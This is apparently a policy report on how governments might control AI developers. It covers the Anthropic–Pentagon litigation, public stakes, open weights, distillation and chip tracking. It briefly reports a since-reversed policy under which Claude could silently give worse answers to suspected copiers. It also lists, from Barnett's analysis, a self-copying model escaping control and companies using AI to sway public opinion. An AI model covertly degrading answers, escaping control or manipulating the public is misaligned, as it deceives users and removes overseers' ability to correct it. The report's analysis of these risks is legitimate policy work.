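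The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Lin pointed to the government's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and its statements to the press. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not address motive because she thought the 2018 Act did not authorise the designation.

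The dispute was still in court in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michael insisted after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Under the 2018 Act, he was right. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

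### Punishing a company and commanding it

The threatened punishment was much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the Northern District of California that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most it could have earned from the $200 million contract. The threat was so large partly because Hegseth's order to contractors also covered their civilian business.

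The narrower designation that survives lets the Department refuse to buy Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Lin agreed that the Department could choose another supplier without any designation. The court dispute is therefore about how much extra harm the government may do to a company it no longer wants to buy from.

Even a complete victory in court would not let the Department decide how Anthropic trains Claude. The two restrictions on the copies the Department already had were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not see what the Department typed or enforce its terms by technical means. An order cancelling those promises could have taken effect at once, without any engineer's help. But if Claude's training made it refuse a task, someone would have to retrain it, and the people who know how to retrain it work for Anthropic. An order covering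 the next model would depend on them even more, since they would still have to build it.

Hegseth might have used the Defense Production Act to issue such an order, but he never did. The Act's best-known power lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if the supplier does not provide the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that a Claude retrained to drop its limits was a product it did not sell. No court has decided whether the Act can force a company to waive such a policy or make such a product.

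The government also still wanted Anthropic's products, and a threat to stop buying is weaker when the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

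Punishing one company may affect other companies more than the one punished. OpenAI announced its "all lawful purposes" agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. As long as several developers can supply similar models, a government can replace one that refuses, which warns the others against refusing. If one developer pulled far ahead, the government could no longer replace it, even though it would most want to give orders then.

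Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a stronger case for the government than Hegseth's posts did. He argues that Lin discounted the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier or ask Congress for a clear rule, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

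### The price of a public stake

A government that owned part of an AI company might be able to influence it without threats. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. OpenAI can give its shares away if its owners agree. If the government takes shares without the owners' consent, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts normally set at market value.

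The talks about the 5% stake valued OpenAI at about $852 billion. The cost of a stake depends on whom the government pays.

| Stake in OpenAI | Existing shares, bought from their owners | New shares, bought from the company |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $44.8 billion |
| 50% | $426 billion | $852 billion |

Buying a stake through new shares costs more than buying it from existing shareholders, because the money goes into the company and makes it more valuable. To own half of OpenAI this way, the government would have to put in as much as the whole company was worth before, $852 billion. OpenAI could then spend that public money on chips and researchers, so an attempt to share control over its AI would also make that AI much more powerful.

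Sanders's office describes a $7 trillion fund. If that is the market value of 50% of the companies' stock, full compensation would cost more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year. The plan is therefore affordable only if courts treat the transfer as a tax, for which the government owes no compensation.

Congress has broad powers to tax, and courts seldom treat a tax as a taking of property. But a law that made a few companies hand over voting shares would be an unusual tax. The companies would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them surrender. The Court also rejected the government's argument that growers had accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. It might be equally sceptical of a rule that made AI companies give up stock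 in return for permission to sell their models.

### What votes the stake would carry

Shares in a company do not always bring control over it. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In June 2025 it approved the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company in return for a single "golden share", which lets the president stop the company from closing plants or moving production abroad, among other things. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration said it would use the veto.

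At an ordinary company with one vote per share, a 5% holder can propose resolutions and ask to inspect records, but it can't block a decision unless the other owners are divided. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, a merger or a change to the company's charter needs more than half of the votes. A holder of exactly 50% can therefore block either, but can't approve one alone.

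Owning a large share of OpenAI or Anthropic would not give a government the control it would have at an ordinary company. OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors, so a government with half the shares could not choose the board. At Anthropic, a government that bought every share except the founders' would still have a minority of the votes, and the trust could still appoint most of the directors. A law that only transferred stock would leave both arrangements in place, so Congress would also have to rewrite them if it wanted Sanders's commission to appoint the people in charge.

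Shareholders also do not vote on what a model should refuse or when to start training the next one. A golden share that required public consent to a release, or to a change in the document that sets out a model's behaviour, would give more control over AI than a large block of ordinary stock. It would leave nearly all the income with the existing owners, so they would have less reason to fight it.

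A large stake would also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a safety rule would delay a model and reduce a developer's value by $20 billion. A government that owned 5% of the developer would lose $1 billion by imposing the rule, and one that owned half would lose $10 billion. If a public fund paid dividends to voters, they might punish politicians whose safety rules reduced those dividends.

### Soft nationalisation and the bills before Congress

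In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predict that the US government will gain control of AI companies gradually, without buying them. They consider a single government project like the Manhattan Project unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, given how much private money is invested in AI and how many people and businesses are involved. They expect officials to choose from many smaller measures, adding more as national security concerns grow, until regulation is hard to distinguish from nationalisation. They think these measures could meet the government's security needs in nearly every scenario, and that it would take full ownership only as a last resort.

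Events in 2026 fit the first part of this prediction well. Within a few months, the US government delayed a model's release, demanded contract terms, threatened to use emergency powers and discussed owning shares. The second part is less certain. Cheng and Katzke assume that enough measures together will give the government what it wants, but Anthropic resisted several at once, and a court struck down most of them. They also describe control moving to the executive branch, and give no reason to expect that the public or other countries would gain any.

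Congress could give officials clearer powers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in force. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
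|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Contains no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI draft, which has one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would come closest to moving control over AI, because a limit on capabilities restricts what a company may train. A rule that only required approval before release would still let a developer use an unreleased model for its own research. Inspectors on site would also help because officials may otherwise not know what a company has built until it announces it, a problem that no shareholding solves.

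Regulation of this kind is far cheaper than ownership. Courts rarely require compensation for a safety rule that leaves a business with most of its value, so the government could obtain a veto over releases without spending $426 billion. However, it could use that veto only to block releases, and most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed.

### Would a coerced company stay at the frontier?

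Even a government with a clear law and enough money might not get what it wanted from an AI company. Hallard argues in a thought experiment that a leading AI company will lose its lead if a state coerces it, because building the next model requires tacit knowledge. The state can take the weights, the code and the buildings, but the people with that knowledge can leave or stop trying.

This could matter quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose every leading developer releases a better model every four months. The government takes over the developer with the world's best model, much of its research staff resigns, and it then needs eight months for each new model. After two years, each rival has released six new models and the seized company has released three, even though the government still owns everything it took.

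No government has seized a frontier AI developer, so the claim that staff would leave after a seizure is a prediction. The best evidence against it comes from takeovers such as those of Aramco and the American railways, where the staff stayed. But those businesses could stay useful without inventing much, which is probably not true of a frontier AI developer.

Rolls-Royce is a harder test for Hallard, because it depended on engineers who were designing something new. In February 1971 the company ran out of money while developing the RB211, a large jet engine for an American airliner. Edward Heath's Conservative government, which generally opposed nationalisation, took over the engine business. Most of the engineers stayed, and Stanley Hooker, who had come out of retirement to help, led the work to fix the design. The engine entered passenger service in 1972 and became the basis of a successful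 family of engines. The government sold the company in 1987.

Rolls-Royce shows that a state can own a high-technology company without ruining it. But the British government was rescuing the company, and its engineers and the government both wanted to finish the same engine. The engineers also had few other places to work, because few other companies made large jet engines and the main ones were in the United States. An AI researcher in San Francisco can join a rival without moving house, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how fast a whole laboratory could prepare to leave. The US government could not simply order them to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour.

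The Anthropic case is slight evidence of how researchers might react to coercion. According to the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. They acted in a personal capacity, and a similar group in the California case had only 38 people, so they may not represent their colleagues. Researchers might also feel differently in a real national emergency.

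Hallard's conclusion therefore looks plausible for a hostile seizure but weak for a rescue or an agreed sale. It also applies more to the next model than to the current one, because a government that only wanted to stop a company or use its existing model could do so with few of the original staff.

### Public laboratories or private companies

The security expert Bruce Schneier favours turning AI companies into public laboratories if they fail. Waiting for failure would avoid several of the problems with seizure. The staff would need new jobs, investors would have lost most of their bargaining power, and compensation could be small. When the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan in 2008, a judge later found that it had exceeded its powers but awarded the shareholders nothing, because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. (An appeals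 court then dismissed the claim on other grounds.)

A plan that depends on a company failing does little about companies that succeed, though, which would have the most control to redistribute. The plan could still matter if a developer with a leading model ran out of money, as Rolls-Royce did with a good engine half finished. The government would then need to act quickly, before richer companies hired the developer's researchers and bought its chips.

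Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes state control of AI in any form. His position has practical merit, because customers can switch between competing private developers and the state can judge those developers from outside, without owning part of them. The case is much weaker if one company gains a lasting lead, since customers would then have no alternative and only a government could impose one.

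David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has warned about state-run AI, and the dispute over Claude illustrates his warning. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, its own income and a right to refuse, whereas the government could replace the head of a government laboratory who raised the same objection. Hegseth's supporters would answer that elected officials should make this decision, and that Congress and the courts can stop them from abusing that power. How safe it is to move control to a state depends largely on whether Congress and the courts could still prevent abuse once the state ran the AI itself.

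## Copies that cannot be recalled: open weights, distillation and theft

A developer can make a finished model available worldwide in an afternoon by publishing its weights, without a court order, a purchase or any transfer of staff. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI did this on 27 July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open-weight model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Stored at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes, which someone could download in about three hours over a fast office connection (one gigabit per second).

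Publication is also permanent. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication ends all of these options for good. This is part of the appeal for users, because nobody else can change or discontinue a model they run themselves. But it also means nobody can take control back. Even a government that seized the developer could not recover the copies already downloaded.

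### How far behind the published models are

Publishing a model's weights gives people only that model's abilities, so much depends on how far it trails the best closed models, whose weights stay private. Researchers usually measure the lag in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

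The research group Epoch AI does the same with its own capabilities index. Government bodies, including AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), run separate tests. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch) reports an earlier CAISI result, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's figure for hacking ability.

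| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

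These figures show no clear trend. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the general lag at three months, so by its measure the gap has since widened slightly, while AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. Researchers also disagree about how large the gap was in the past. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but Raschka's method puts R1 130 days behind.

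Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory discovers something new, such as training models to reason at length, and stays ahead until others work out how it was done. They count three such cycles since 2022 and find that the time open models took to catch up with the first closed model halved from each cycle to the next, though three cycles are a small sample for a trend.

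All these measurements cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a developer's power also depends on the models it keeps private. The measured lag also varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are secret and developers cannot prepare for them.

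A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by yaroslavvb, gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on one index and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

Open models also tend to perform unevenly across tasks. Kimi K3 came third among all models on a general index, according to Xinhua. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The gap extends to ordinary office work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open models struggled even with the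 well-defined ones (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### Developers can stop publishing

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but they can choose not to publish the next model's. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba did the same with some of its strongest Qwen models, but in August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model yet (Zhang (2026), *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major US laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, and that Washington debated banning them but decided against it.

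The larger uncertainty is in China, where most of the best open models come from. In July, officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through a developer's own servers. If officials applied such a rule to published weights, foreigners could still use new Chinese models through the developers' servers but could no longer download the weights.

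So far the releases have continued, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the proposal. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist reads the October proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the releases when it wants to. A country that expects to get its AI from open models in 2028 therefore depends on decisions that Chinese officials and a few companies have not yet made.

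### Distillation and theft

Developers that publish nothing still lose some of their lead. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model learns to give similar answers for much less than the original research cost, although the company never obtains the stronger model's weights. Cloutier and colleagues give this as one reason no advance stays secret for long.

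In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, which an ordinary programmer might send, so Anthropic could hardly have spotted the accounts individually. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

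Anthropic said it had built tools to detect such traffic, tightened its checks on accounts and shared information with other companies. It also adopted a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The episode shows that distillation is hard to stop because developers earn their money by selling answers, and anything they do to make those answers less useful to a copier may also harm a paying customer.

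But distillation can copy only what appears in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks, which is plausible because closed developers block many questions about hacking. If a developer keeps its best model for its own use, rivals cannot distil it, so open models could fall further behind just when the leader has the most capabilities it wants to conceal.

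Theft would give the thief the whole model. A stolen copy is as permanent as a published one, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone. Theft does little to share control, though, because the copy would go to whoever was able to steal it, most likely a foreign state or a criminal group. The developer might not find out, and a government that had planned to take control from one company could then face a second holder it did not know about.

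### How many copies a holder can run

A university that downloads Kimi K3 gets the same model as a cloud company, but can do much less with it because it has fewer chips. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Eight recent AI chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each can together hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for one copy of Kimi K3 and its working memory. One copy can process many jobs at once, perhaps 50 if they are demanding. The chip counts in this table are assumed round numbers, and the calculations assume that each holder uses all its chips for Kimi K3.

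| Holder | Chips | Copies running | Jobs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 500 | 62 | 3,100 |
| Mid-sized state | 20,000 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Large cloud company | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 6,250,000 |

Three thousand simultaneous jobs would help a university a great deal. But the cloud company could run 2,000 times as many and use them to write software, design products or search for weaknesses in other people's systems. Different assumptions about memory or speed would change every row by about the same factor, so the ratio would barely change.

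The university could rent enough chips to run one more copy for about $280,000 a year, assuming a price of $4 per chip per hour. But the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips would need to have some to spare. Moonshot itself ran short and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not serve the demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

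Most holders of a model's weights also could not build a successor, because they would lack the chips and much of the information about how the model was trained. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Some kinds of harm, however, need very little computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Published weights therefore spread the ability to do damage far more evenly than the ability to compete with a cloud company.

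### What falling costs change

Running a model of any given ability is quickly becoming cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Some costs have fallen even faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

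This helps anyone who only needs access to a certain level of ability, since waiting makes it affordable. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. But much of the saving presumably comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation, so people who run their own copies will benefit only if somebody keeps publishing such models.

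Cheaper AI does not help a latecomer catch up. If each chip does 13 times as much useful work, the university's 62 copies do the work of about 800 of today's copies and the cloud company's do the work of 1.6 million, so the ratio is still 2,000 to one. Falling costs also make a dangerous ability harder to contain, because each year more people can afford to run a model that has it.

### The dispute over release

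Supporters of open release see it as a check on concentrated power. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that a few laboratories have begun to act as governors of a technology they only build, and cites Anthropic's policy on competing models as an example. Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe, pointing out that aviation and medicine improved when many people could find and correct mistakes. Because access to weights alone is not enough, Konwinski proposes a research commons with its own large computers, funded by public and philanthropic money.

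Opponents of open weights worry that nobody can withdraw a model's abilities after its release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* sets out an argument between Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI. Delangue says a defence that stops one attack can protect against millions more, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. CAISI found that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, which supports Papadatos's side.

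People and companies in this debate often have a commercial interest in its outcome. Dean Ball, who has described a world dominated by open weights as "a dystopian hellscape", works for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. Databricks and Hugging Face benefit when good open models exist.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Open weights limit a developer's power to overcharge customers or cut them off, because customers can use the open model instead. This partly addresses Carvalho's fear that whole economies could come to depend on a few AI companies. But open weights do little to limit what a developer can do with a million chips and a better model of its own. The case for publishing weights is therefore good for models whose misuse society can absorb, but weak for a model that would let a small group cause a disaster, because publishing it would add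 that danger without removing the developer's advantage.

### When a few months matter

Data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, can be used to convert a time lag into a difference in ability. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla calculates from these data that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If the length doubles every T months and the lag is L months, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. With Mozilla's figures that is 2^0.8, or 1.74, so when the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

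A lag of that size is harmless where a model only has to meet a fixed standard. A school that needs a competent maths tutor loses little by using last summer's model. For dangerous abilities the lag is even useful, since AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems.

The result changes if AI starts to speed up AI research. If the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to one month while the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 2^4.4, or about 21, and the open model would manage tasks of 34 minutes against the leader's 12 hours. Followers might speed up too. Mozilla finds that the task length for open models has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed ones. But followers have been catching up with models they could study and distil, and a leader that far ahead could stop selling access.

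A lead of a few months is decisive in a direct contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender of the same network, if the side that is ahead can win before the other catches up. Publishing the model's weights would then come too late to restore a balance. A government that wanted to use publication as a check on a developer would have to order it while the lead was still small, and only for a model it was willing to leave in anyone's hands permanently.

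## Chips and data centres: what can still be found and taken

A government that can't recall a model's weights can still find most of the machines that run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025 and drew 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Its owner could not hide it, move it quickly or run it for long without a very large supply of electricity.

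Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But unlike an oilfield, chips can be moved before they are installed, and they become outdated within years.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

No public register of AI chips exists, so researchers rely on estimates. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, news and existing lists for systems that, when they started up, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. They found about 500, which they think make up 10–20% of world capacity.

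Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the sellers instead. It uses chip companies' reported revenue to work out how many chips they delivered, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* relies on customs records and domestic production to work out how chips are divided between countries.

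| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% |
| Epoch AI | Chips delivered since 2022, by country | United States 72%, China about 10% |
| Epoch AI | Chips by owner, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% |

The estimates for the United States are close to each other, although their methods are very different. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Governments and universities have fallen far behind companies, whose share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to data from Pilz and colleagues.

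The companies that train the best models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A state that seized OpenAI would therefore acquire rental contracts, and to get the chips it would have to deal with the companies that own them.

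The companies that rent out computing power are still expanding. OpenAI, one of their main customers, has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its share before the AI boom. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five companies in the table would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they increasingly need outside money.

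Epoch AI also tracks data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements. By September it had covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government that can demand sales records and electricity bills should be able to find most of the remaining compute located on its own territory.

### Barnett's plan and how governments could lose it

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they decided it was too dangerous. The paper is about restraining AI rather than redistributing control of it, but both would require officials to know where the chips are and how they are being used.

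Under Barnett's plan, states would ban any training run above a set amount of compute. They would move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Other countries would check all of this. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous, a category in which Barnett includes models that could help build dangerous successors.

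Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The last column of the table applies them to redistribution, which Barnett does not discuss.

| Group | What happens | Barnett's rating | Effect on late redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Hinders seizure, but spreads compute by itself |
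| Hardware | States lose track of new chips | Difficult | Hinders rationing, but may give more countries a supply |
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring | Reversible | Hinders limits on use; a state can still take the chips |
| Training limit | Developers train across many small sites | Difficult | Lets small owners pool their chips |
| Training limit | Algorithms improve | Almost impossible | Lets small owners train better models, and large owners too |
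| Training limit | New methods appear, or models gain ability by running longer | Almost impossible | Unclear; longer running favours whoever has most chips |
| Training limit | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Little direct effect |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one | Almost impossible | A new holder cannot prove that it has the only copy |
| Dangerous models | The weights get out | Almost impossible | Spreads use permanently, including to attackers |
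| Dangerous models | A model that can run and copy itself gets out | Almost impossible | May leave nobody with control to hand over |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Hinders any transfer that interrupts service |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Hinders any transfer they oppose |
| Politics | States refuse foreign inspection | Reversible | Hinders sharing between countries |
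| Politics | Nobody punishes violations | Reversible | Hinders sharing between countries |
| Politics | Power spreads to more countries, or war breaks out | Difficult | More holders, but agreement is harder |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for company influence looks too optimistic. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion. A company with that much influence would also use it to resist losing it.

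The effect of better algorithms is particularly uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and only 28 at the fast one. At the fast rate, a school could soon train today's best model, and seizing data centres would do little to control who had a model that capable, though the data centres' owners would have much better ones by then.

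Redistribution can also succeed with more chips missing than restraint can. A ban on dangerous training fails if one hidden group of chips is large enough for one dangerous run, but a government that wanted to shift the balance of computing power could miss 5% of the chips and still succeed.

Some of Barnett's advice would make it harder to share control. Barnett wants governments to keep chip production among a few companies, limit what small buyers can purchase directly and steer those buyers towards renting. A university that rented would have compute only as long as the cloud company, or the government supervising it, allowed. Governments could reduce this problem by letting many organisations own chips housed in a few monitored buildings, since Barnett's plan depends more on where the chips are than on who owns them.

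Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can tell in advance when the option will disappear. This argument is reasonable for cheap steps such as registering chips, but weaker for restricting sales, which would certainly harm small buyers now to guard against a loss of unknown probability.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If a developer hands its best model to the state and promises to delete its own copies, the state would struggle to check that it had. Training a large model puts copies of the weights on many machines and saves further versions, any of which would fit on a portable drive. Barnett adds that even a tamper-proof log of the training would not prove that every copy was gone, because someone could reconstruct the weights from the physical signals a chip gives off. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider, and an honest developer could not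 prove that it hadn't.

A state can therefore demand exclusive control of a model but cannot verify that it has it. It can verify much more about its control of chips, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Taking the chips would limit how much work a hidden copy of the model could do and make it hard to train a successor.

Seizing training clusters would not stop a copy of a model from running, because running a model takes so few chips. Suppose that training needs 100,000 chips and one running copy needs 16. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. That stock could form four training clusters or about 29,000 groups that each run a copy. Officials might find the four clusters from their electricity use, but they would have little hope of finding 29,000 cupboard-sized groups of machines.

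### Seizing chips once, or reserving new ones

If the operators cooperated, a state could probably redirect a working data centre within days, because cloud companies regularly move customers between machines. Without their cooperation it would take longer, especially at Google, where about three quarters of the compute comes from chips it designed itself, and a developer used to Nvidia's chips would have to adapt its software first. Building replacement capacity would take even longer. Installing delivered chips can take weeks or months, and the largest data centres take just under two years to go from empty land to operation.

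The government would also have to pay for the chips it took. Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, half of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide would cost about $300 billion, although newer chips provide more computing power for the money.

The computing power the government had bought would soon be a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table assumes that the world's total stock keeps growing at that rate. It compares a state that seizes half of all existing chips with one that seizes none but reserves a fifth of all new ones.

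| Policy | Share of world compute at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize half of existing chips, once | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Reserve a fifth of new chips | 0% | 12% | 17% |

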